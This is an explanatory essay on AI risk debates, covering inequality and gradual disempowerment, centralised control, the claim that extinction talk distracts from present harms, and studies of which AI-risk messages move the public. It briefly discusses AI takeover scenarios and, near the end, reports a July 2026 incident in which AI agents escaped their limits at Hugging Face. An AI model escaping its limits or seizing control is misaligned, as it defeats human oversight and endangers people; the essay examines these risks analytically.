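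The figures are part of Kasirzadeh's story, not a forecast. They show how much the scenario differs from gradual disempowerment. Kasirzadeh's society breaks down, whereas an economy in which people have lost their influence might run smoothly and look prosperous. The flowchart paper nevertheless groups the two as gradual loss of control.

She answers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is much more closely connected. COVID-19, she says, showed how quickly a local crisis can become a global one. The pandemic does show that a crisis can spread quickly and do enormous damage, but the world recovered, and an existential catastrophe requires a permanent collapse.

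Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh sees the complexity as an advantage because it gives governments a reason to monitor how harms combine and look for early warnings. But she doesn't say how to set the thresholds beyond which society becomes fragile, and calls for simulations to test and refine the idea. Until somebody does that work, a supporter can fit almost any series of bad events into the theory.

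Jedlička makes the same complaint about Kasirzadeh as about Kulveit and colleagues, that the feedback they describe only makes matters worse. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of accumulating risk zigzags to allow for partial recoveries. In her 2040 story, though, the recoveries are always small.

### What wages can show

The points above are about how AI might affect the distribution of money and power. Whether AI is already increasing inequality is a separate question, and the most common measures can overstate or understate its effect.

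A shift of income from workers to owners would lower labour's share of American GDP. Kulveit and colleagues report that this share has stayed stable at around 60% for over a century, a period that included the arrival of assembly lines, computers and the internet. This is evidence against the idea that automation in general must shrink the workers' share. But their paper came out in January 2025, so the figure cannot reflect the effect of the AI agents that companies have started using since.

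Wages could rise for a while whether AI ends up enriching workers or replacing them, so healthy wages would not show which outcome to expect. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, inspired by the work of the economists Korinek and Suh, AI steadily takes over the remaining tasks. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

Entry-level jobs might give an earlier signal. A firm that expects AI to do junior accountants' work in five years has less reason to train them now, and a student has less reason to study accounting. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Openings for young people could therefore shrink before AI can do their jobs. A fall in junior hiring might reflect what AI does today, what employers expect it to do, or an ordinary downturn in that industry. Studies that compare young workers in jobs exposed to AI with similar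 workers elsewhere can help rule out a downturn, but they have trouble separating the first two explanations.

Who owns the companies may matter more than any of this. In an economy that produces 100, workers might receive 60 and owners 40. If AI doubled output to 200 while labour's share fell from 60% to 30%, workers would still receive 60, but owners would receive 140. Incomes would become more equal if every household owned an equal stake, because a larger part of everyone's income would be the same for all. But if a tenth of households owned nearly everything, the gap between them and everyone else would grow much wider, even if no one's wage fell.

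Control of AI is concentrated, at least among companies. Jedlička writes that seven large American technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research. His list is rough, since it names Apple and Tesla but not OpenAI or Anthropic, and it shows who makes decisions about AI more than who profits from it. Pension funds own shares in many of these companies, so a clerk may have a small stake in the company whose AI replaces her, but she has no say in what it builds.

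A better measure of disempowerment would therefore include decisions as well as income. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and what share of GDP comes from AI rather than from labour or other capital.

### A takeover of equals

Inequality and AI takeover are connected, but not so closely that a talk about one is also a talk about the other. A speaker who says that inequality leads to an AI takeover has skipped several steps in the argument.

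Most inequality has led to neither catastrophe. A country can have billionaires, stagnant wages and badly unequal schools for decades while its citizens still vote governments out and its army still obeys the law. These are serious problems whether or not they contribute to anything worse. For ordinary inequality to become an existential risk, rich people would have to turn money into power that nobody can check, and keep that power permanently.

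An AI takeover could also happen in an equal society. If everybody in a country had the same income and a cooperative of all citizens owned the only advanced AI company, its engineers could still build a powerful system with the wrong goals. That system could take over just as easily, because equal ownership of the company doesn't determine what its AI will do.

Equality would not rule out gradual disempowerment either, because everyone could receive the same generous allowance and still have little influence over the institution that pays it. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* opens with a note correcting readers who thought its main concern was inequality between people. It argues that AI which replaces labour gives society less incentive to care about people in general, and makes those who already hold power more effective and harder to displace.

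Inequality can still make each danger worse. Companies with more money can lobby harder against rules on their own products, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A government that depends on one supplier for its administration and defence may find it hard to regulate that supplier. And if only two or three organisations run the most capable systems, fewer things have to go wrong. A speaker can honestly make these points, but they are about who controls AI, and a chart of household incomes is poor evidence for them.

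### When safety means central control

The two concerns can also call for opposite policies. In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Ngo (2025) described two groups who worry about AI and might end up almost at war with each other.

One group fears anarchy, because improving a biological weapon once took one of the world's best biologists, and with AI's help perhaps almost anybody could do it. The natural defence is central control, which means keeping dangerous systems away from terrorists and supervising AI companies closely. The other group fears that a few officials, companies or countries will control the AI that everyone else relies on. It wants to spread power out, for instance by letting anyone download and run advanced models.

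Publishing a model stops a company from keeping it to itself, but nobody can recall it if a terrorist has a copy. Moving all advanced work into one government project would stop companies from racing each other, but it would also put the AI that a coup plotter needs in one place. Ngo warned that centralising power over AI might even create the conditions for an AI takeover. A rogue system would then have one organisation to capture instead of several.

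A commenter on the talk replied that human survival might require restrictions on open models and perhaps centralized development, so effective altruists should be ready to win power struggles over AI. This argument is hard to dismiss if an AI takeover is both likely and close, since having several competing developers would help little if each were about to lose control. But acting on it would expose everyone else to the known danger of concentrated power in order to reduce the disputed risk of an AI takeover. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo had already warned that people who believe it is their job to ensure a good outcome tend to start controlling others. He recommended work on mechanisms that would stop power from becoming too concentrated even after AI reaches human level.

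Ngo also linked these fears to American politics, saying that Democrats and East Coast elites worry more about anarchy, while Republicans and their Silicon Valley allies worry more about centralization. This division is too neat, since many people on the American left want to break up large technology companies because they hold too much power. Another commenter objected that some technology leaders who praise decentralization would benefit from controlling AI themselves. Ngo accepted that he should have distinguished what people campaign for from what they really want.

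For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight of advanced AI development, similar to international controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulating harms, a network of regulators in different sectors could watch for problems and share what they find. This is sensible, and some laws could serve both purposes. But the proposal leaves open who would oversee the central body, which is the most important question for anyone worried about a coup.

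Recruiters face the same conflict. Someone who joins because she distrusts a handful of powerful companies may be dismayed to learn that her new colleagues want a single international authority to decide who can build advanced AI. Ngo thinks an agency that can only approve or forbid systems is not enough, and that the rules need checks and balances both sides can trust. His model is the US Constitution, which had to guard against both anarchy and concentrated power, but he admitted that he did not yet know what the equivalent for AI would look like.

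## Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Disagreement about central control is one reason people who work on present harms distrust talk of an AI takeover. Their better-known complaint is that such talk takes attention and money away from people AI is already hurting. This complaint became prominent in 2023, after a series of public warnings about extinction.

### The charge of 2023

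In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and three co-authors replied within days on behalf of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. DAIR (2023) supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that identify synthetic media, but argued that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

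Gebru and her colleagues wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They therefore saw concentrated power as one of the problems that talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted from. They also objected that such language makes a machine seem responsible for what its builders do. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and holding them responsible for what their products generate.

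That June the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editorial's claim that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial's other complaints, that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the debate. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* added environmental damage to the neglected harms, citing an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling.

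Few of the critics explained how the distraction was supposed to work, but Blake Richards and three co-authors did in the magazine *Noema*. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so one subject can come to dominate.

The charge that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms contains three claims, and each needs different evidence. The first is that hearing about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. The second is that talk of catastrophe pushes those harms out of the news and off the legislative agenda. The third is that it draws money and researchers away from work on them.

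### Headlines and public concern

The claim about what people care about is the easiest to test. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in three online experiments between February and June 2024, which they report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans for Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3.

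One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the headlines consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real ones in the style of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 included all three questions.

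The table shows the effects of reading the existential headlines. The P values are corrected for testing many hypotheses at once, since Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 in advance. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
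| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Headlines about extinction made participants somewhat more worried about extinction but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. If anything, most ratings of immediate harm went up. Whichever headlines they had read, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

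The exception is the fall in perceived impact in Study 2, which narrowly misses significance. The fall of 0.42 points isn't trivial. It is about 5% of the length of the scale, compared with 6–7% for the rise in existential concern on the five-point question. Someone who saw only Study 2 could reasonably think the critics had a point.

Study 3 is better evidence because it had more participants, and each rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. It found no fall. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect on impact, which is consistent with a slight distraction but not with one as large as in Study 2. However, Study 3 included no Britons, so it could not repeat the British part of the earlier experiment.

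Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, said in response to the paper that he had been wrong about distraction, but that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier for other reasons.

The result applies to a single reading of five headlines, so it cannot show how three years of coverage affect a newspaper's priorities or a foundation's budget. Ratings also let people express more worry about every risk at once, while a committee with time for one hearing has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did collect some rankings, which force a choice, but they judged the distraction claim on the ratings. Reading their headlines about extinction is also different from hearing a speaker call biased software a trivial problem by comparison.

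Hoes said in her summary, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" reducing alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as evidence about effects on agenda-setting, funding or regulators' attention.

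### News coverage and legislation

Catastrophic risks do not seem to take up a large part of news coverage of AI risks, which suggests that they are not crowding out present harms there. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined news media in 27 countries and sorted the risks they reported into six categories. Societal risks came first and legal risks second. Existential risks came fifth in most regions, ahead only of environmental risks, and fourth in Europe. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also found that journalists concentrate on tangible effects on society, and that misinformation ranks higher in the news than in academic papers on AI risk.

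These rankings are hard to reconcile with the idea that newspapers write about little except doomsday. But they cover only one period, and they count stories without measuring their influence. A single front-page warning from a famous scientist could matter more than fifty reports about chatbots.

Swoboda and colleagues looked for the same effect in politics. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of warnings about extinction, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, had said that month that putting hypothetical harms ahead of existing ones diverts resources and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". In California in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed a bill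 on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

The critics' best example is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, while democracy, human rights and fairness shared the fourth. The organisers said existing international and national bodies were better placed to handle present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find the focus on catastrophe natural for an international meeting, and compare it to a climate summit that spends more time on global warming than on local air pollution. That is a fair defence of the agenda, but the ministers and company leaders at the summit still gave much less of their time to people working on discrimination.

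None of these cases shows what would have happened without the warnings. A legislature that passed seven bills on deepfakes might otherwise have passed nine, or it might have passed four because nobody was paying attention to AI. Risto Uuk, one of the co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The examples are easy to check, but Uuk and his co-authors chose them to assess an argument against their field, and a critic might have chosen others.

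### Money and researchers

Swoboda and colleagues draw partly on a 2023 analysis that compared attention and funding before and after that spring's warnings. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose. Once the analyst adjusted for general interest in AI, searches for copyright tended to fall when searches about extinction rose, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League tended to rise by a similar amount. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence, because many other things could have affected the searches, and the analyst worked in AI governance and felt closer to the people worried about extinction.

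Grants to some of the critics grew over the same period. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. Its support for Gebru's institute went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. These grants rule out a sudden collapse in the groups' funding, but foundations take months to approve a grant, so the decisions may have been under way before the warnings.

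Larger sums followed in October 2025, when ten American foundations, including Ford, Mozilla and Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Causeartist's *Humanity AI awards $18M to shape AI for the public good* (2026) reports that nine organisations, including Gebru's institute, then received $500,000 each.

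Money for AI safety has grown much faster. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list that relies heavily on best guesses, estimates grants from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) at $400 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026. Grants from all the listed funders total roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting. The ten foundations have promised an average of $100 million a year. These totals are not strictly comparable, because the foundations' programme is only part of what donors, governments and universities spend on present harms. Estimates of safety funding usually leave that spending out, as *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* does deliberately, and nobody seems to track both together.

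But a widening funding gap does not show that work on extinction has taken money from work on present harms. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and there is little sign that they would otherwise have spent it on problems such as biased hiring software. The foundations that have long funded work on such problems are giving more than before. The critics would have a stronger case if they could name a foundation that cut its programme on present harms to pay for work on extinction.

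The evidence on researchers is harder to interpret. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on AI safety and ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. Researchers are evidently still working on ethics. But the safety category is a poor measure of how many people work on catastrophe, because its keywords also cover ordinary reliability and security problems.

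Roytburg and Miller also found that 83% of collaborations stay within one camp, and that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two. This could mean that the camps draw on separate pools of people and so don't compete much, or equally that a student who joins one camp would otherwise have joined the other. Co-authorship data can't settle this because they don't show what anyone would have worked on instead. Asking new safety researchers about their second choice of career would be more useful.

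### The opposite worry

Some people who fear extinction make the reverse complaint, that talk of present harms distracts from catastrophe. Some recruiters, for example, fear losing students to work on bias. Others think the word "safety" has become so closely associated with bias and discrimination that officials in the Trump administration stop listening when they hear it, even if they would take a warning about loss of control seriously.

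There are signs of this in politics. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, although it could not rule out a catastrophe. Newsom's veto is another sign. Swoboda and colleagues cite it to show that concern about catastrophe does not dominate legislation, but one of his reasons was that a focus on the largest models overlooked the risks from smaller, specialised ones. He also mentioned the burden on California's AI companies, so it is hard to say how much the first reason mattered to him.

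Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the reverse effect, whether reading about immediate harms changes people's concern about existential risks. Hoes and Gilardi came close, because one of their groups read only about immediate harms and then rated existential risks. Their article, however, discusses only the effects of the existential-risk headlines. Their data and code are public, so another researcher could estimate the reverse effect fairly easily.

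Whether talk of present harms distracts from catastrophe is a separate question and may have a different answer. People already worry a lot about misinformation and lost jobs, and five headlines on another subject are unlikely to change that. Their concern about extinction is lower and probably less settled. Reading about present harms could weaken it by making extinction look like science fiction, or strengthen it by making AI look dangerous in general.

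### Can concern about one help the other?

Concern about catastrophe and concern about present harms may instead be complements, so that attention to one increases attention to the other or makes progress on it easier. The rise in concern about immediate harms in Study 1 is some evidence for this, though the effect was weaker in Study 3. Narayanan thinks that campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics have also helped each other politically since Biden's order, despite being generally unwilling to work together.

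People worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms may want some of the same laws. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. The disclosure rules that Gebru and her colleagues asked for are a plausible example, because an outside expert who can see how a company built its model is better able to look for bias and for signs that the model might be dangerous. Price adds that early decisions about a technology can restrict later ones, so regulators who learn to supervise today's systems may be better prepared for more powerful ones.

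The two groups' priorities overlap only partly. Swoboda and colleagues accept that removing biased and toxic material from training data might be a priority for people concerned with present harms but do nothing to prevent extinction. A pause in training would slow the arrival of more powerful systems, but it wouldn't help someone wrongly refused a loan by existing software. Even if both groups want an AI regulator, its inspectors will have to decide what to inspect first.

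The right choice depends on how large the risk of catastrophe is, and that is the two sides' real disagreement. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he treats that rate as a crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that might kill everyone. He thinks *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger with that much confidence.

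This is a good argument against ignoring catastrophe, but it doesn't show how much attention catastrophe should get. That also depends on what the attention would achieve, and an inspector who can stop a biased lending system this year may have no idea how to stop a takeover. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% will still think some inspectors should move to that problem, while someone who puts it at one in a billion will call the move a distraction. Experiments with headlines won't change the second person's mind, because they don't measure the risk of extinction.

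## Which subjects move the public to act?

Hoes and Gilardi measured how worried people were after reading about AI, but a campaign also needs some of those people to act. Polls are a poor guide to who will, because people can easily tell a pollster they are concerned without doing anything about it. Two message tests, one American and one British, measured more directly which subjects make people willing to act. Human extinction came last in both. The most effective subject differed between the two tests, and inequality also did badly in the American one.

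### Eighteen messages on six themes

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey ran on October 20 and 21, 2025, and included three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

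Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling. Unlike ratings, it makes respondents choose between the messages.

The 1,063 respondents answered 15,945 questions. Each question showed four messages, which makes 63,780 showings, or about 3,543 per message. The simplest score for a message is the number of times people picked it as best, minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by its showings. A message with 1,200 best picks and 600 worst picks would score 600 ÷ 3,543, or about +0.17. A score near zero can mean that nobody felt strongly about the message, or that half the respondents loved it and the other half hated it.

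Jobs was the highest-scoring subject, followed by children. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so wording seemed to matter least for that subject. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly well. People picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst more often than as best, and existential risk scored lowest.

A theme's average can depend heavily on one message. A message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole mental health theme. The theme's other two messages averaged about zero. One clumsy message could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme generally mattered more than its style.

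According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary from one of the organisations behind the paper, repeats the claim. In the detailed results, however, existential risk came last or second-last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The detailed results are therefore a better guide for university campaigns.

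### What a ranking can't show

Respondents pick one best and one worst message in every question, so the 18 scores add up to zero if each message appears equally often. Some messages will therefore have negative scores, however persuasive the whole set is.

Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group that saw no message, so they could rank messages but not tell whether a low-ranked one had any effect. Their conclusion that messages about existential risk are "ineffective" therefore goes further than their data. Suppose that 10% of people would sign a petition without any message, 15% after a message about extinction, and 25% after one about jobs. The extinction message would rank below the jobs message but still increase signatures by half. If the figures were instead 10%, 10% and 20%, the ranking would be the same, but the extinction message would have no effect. The ranking is still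 useful to a campaigner who has room for only one message on a leaflet.

Respondents were also guessing what would get them to a protest, and a message that seems compelling on a screen may not get them to attend. A field experiment avoids this problem. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes one that researchers ran with Extinction Rebellion UK. They showed Facebook advertisements for local climate events to over 350,000 users in three British cities, randomly varied the wording and pictures, and looked at which versions got people to engage. Nobody seems to have run an experiment of similar scale comparing different AI risks.

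### The British trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In its randomised trial, made public in March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about one of eleven harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act on it. On the resulting index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of the eleven.

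The meaning of extinction's score of 14 depends on how the index was built. The score isn't the percentage of readers who were willing to act. The index can't simply run from the least persuasive harm to the most persuasive, because the lowest score would then be 0. If zero stands for people who read nothing, extinction had about a seventh of the effect of environmental harms. But the index might instead average several measures, each scaled from the least persuasive harm to the most. Extinction could then have come last on most of them and still have made its readers considerably more willing to act.

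Over a quarter of the participants in the trial signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence than a questionnaire answer, but this figure covers all participants, whatever they read. If each person read about one harm and the groups were equal in size, about 315 people read about each. The signing rates for two harms would then have to differ by roughly seven percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

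| | Trippenbach and colleagues | Social Change Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,063 Americans | 3,467 British adults |
| Subjects | Six themes, three messages each | Eleven harms |
| Task | Pick the best and worst of four messages | Read about a harm, then report willingness to act |
| Real action measured | None | Signing a petition |
| Highest | Jobs, then children | Environmental harms |
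| Lowest | Existential risk | Human extinction |

The two studies disagree about which subjects rank highest partly because the American test had no environmental theme and the British trial did not cover children's use of AI companions. Their agreement about which subjects rank lowest is harder to dismiss, since the two teams used different methods in different countries.

Both teams want the public to press for action on AI. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to engage the public on AI risk, and their co-authors work for the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They count themselves among the people whom warnings of extinction moved to act, so they had no obvious reason to want the subject to fail. Social Change Lab has closer ties to environmentalism. According to its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects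 seek donors, its founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion and its recent supporters include the Climate Emergency Fund. Given these ties, its finding that environmental harms work best is a good reason for another group to repeat the trial, though Social Change Lab registered the trial in advance, which limits how far anyone could have steered the result.

### Why worry about jobs may not lead to protest

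The two tests conflict most clearly on job loss, because both included it. In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), and 57% were concerned about AI's effect on employment. Only its effect on relationships worried more people, at 60%.

Trippenbach and colleagues found a possible explanation in their focus groups. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as political. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A clerk who fears that software will replace her may sign up for an evening course, which could be sensible but doesn't support a campaign.

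*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* draws on surveys of 37,097 people in 38 European countries, and its title states the main result. If people who expect AI to take their jobs also lose faith in politics, a campaign that stresses job losses could discourage the people it hopes to recruit.

People can also act on other worries privately, in ways politicians wouldn't notice. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* describes a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults in which 42% said they deliberately limited their AI use, mostly because of privacy and security.

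### Inequality and the people who do act

The American results are discouraging for anyone who expects messages about inequality to work better than messages about extinction. They also fit poorly with the argument by Trippenbach and colleagues that people see AI as part of a system that already works against them. Poorer respondents in the five-country survey were more worried about AI, and the paper links this to a wider sense of grievance. If that is right, messages about inequality should have done well.

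Many people believe that AI will benefit others rather than themselves. According to Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*, researchers at King's College London found the British public deeply sceptical that the economic gains will be shared fairly. A former teacher in Lancashire told interviewers for *UK Compass*, a 2026 study of British opinion, that AI was "for those people up there". But people who already believe this may learn nothing from hearing it again, and may doubt that a petition would change who benefits.

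Responses varied by age, with people aged 25 to 34 responding more strongly to inequality than to any other theme. Worries about rent and careers may explain this, but Trippenbach and colleagues do not establish the reason.

Averages may also be the wrong measure, because most people never protest about anything. Seismic looked for the minority who might. It sorted its respondents into twenty groups by their answers to fifteen questions about AI and the world, then selected five groups that were both worried about AI and ready to take civic action.

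One group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", represents about 20 million people across the five countries. They use AI heavily and go to protests much more often than average. They are also twice as likely as other respondents to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job. In focus groups, some of them talked about exploitation and rich "tech bros" who see only money. Another group, the "World Guardians", represents about 31 million people who vote, sign petitions and worry less about their own jobs than about society. More than half are concerned about AI making decisions in war and in politics.

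A theme that does poorly with the average American might therefore still appeal to the people most likely to protest. But Seismic did not run the message test on these groups, and a few remarks in a focus group are weak evidence. The same reasoning could also apply to messages about extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues did not test concentration of power separately. A message about three companies that control the most capable AI might do better than one about unequal incomes, because it gives people somebody to oppose. But FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from stories centred on corporate interests and inevitable harm, and instead explaining how people can design AI to reduce bias and serve the public.

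### Are people unwilling to think about extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why messages about extinction fail. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence for these reasons in the case of AI, and each reason has problems.

The first is fear of death. Terror management theory holds that reminders of death make people defensively dismiss the message and cling to what they already believe, which suggests that the title of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would put people off. But Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction raised concern about it, and a March 2026 event at Harvard about the book had a similar effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would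 cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it.

The survey is weak evidence about what would move the public to act, because it measured beliefs and its respondents had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Still, they didn't reject talk of death. The story that Trippenbach and colleagues consider most gripping, the suicide of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, is also about death.

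The second reason is that people underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. Psychologists have found this many times, even among highly educated people. This bias might explain why a scenario such as *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to a newcomer. It explains much less about the results of a test of short messages, because people can reject a message without thinking about rates of growth.

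The third is the self-reference effect, the tendency of people to engage more with information they can connect to their own lives. This fits the high score for jobs but not three other results. Messages about children came second even among people without children. The over-65s responded especially strongly to jobs, although many of them must have retired. When Clearer Thinking asked people about AI's effects on their own lives and on society, 43% were more concerned for society and only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves.

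A message can even be less convincing when it is about the people hearing it. Engagious, an American focus group firm, tested the argument that AI makes people dumber. The argument was unconvincing because people who used AI did not think it had made *them* dumber. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) also reports that the same people worried a lot about AI's effect on children's education.

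Social Change Lab's results point to a broader explanation. Willingness to act was associated with anger, a sense that the harm was close, and concern for other people. Anxiety and fatalism did not predict it. Extinction is frightening, but it gives most people nobody in particular to be angry with, and it can easily make them feel that nothing will help. These findings are associations, so an angrier message might not work better.

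### One victim of a nerve agent

Messages about extinction might also do badly because people cannot picture it. Tabi Ward and her co-authors studied how much this matters in an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. They wrote two short stories about each of several risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. One story was about a single victim, and the other gave statistics about the scale of the problem. Participants read one story and rated their concern about AI before and after.

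Every story raised concern, but stories about a single victim raised it more. Participants also found these stories more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that vividness accounted for the difference. This explanation is less certain than the other findings because participants rated vividness themselves, and a story that upset them for some other reason might also have seemed more vivid.

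The most compelling story was about one victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only story about a hypothetical future event; the others came from news reports. This counts against the idea that people respond only to harms that have already happened. A speaker discussing future harms may do better by describing one person in one town than eight billion people. But this was a single story about a chemical weapon, not an AI takeover, and Ward measured concern without asking anyone to act.

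Social Change Lab similarly found that reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. A plausible reason is that most people know how wars kill but have to work out for themselves how software could cause extinction.

### When a real example arrived

Even a vivid story about AI risk can seem like fiction. Trippenbach and colleagues stress the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. In August 2025, Google searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. Searches for regulation had stayed near zero despite years of public warnings about extinction. The paper acknowledges that searches are volatile and don't show who will still care a month later.

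Nuclear war is the obvious counterexample, because it frightened millions into action although it had never happened. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that everybody had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many campaigners remembered the bombing of their own cities. AI had no equivalent when they wrote. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was much less terrible, but it gave speakers a real case of AI agents escaping their limits.

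Engagious tested messages in two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. In the first round, at the end of July, the script began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

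For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Future risks that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible, and people began to mention *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* without being dismissive.

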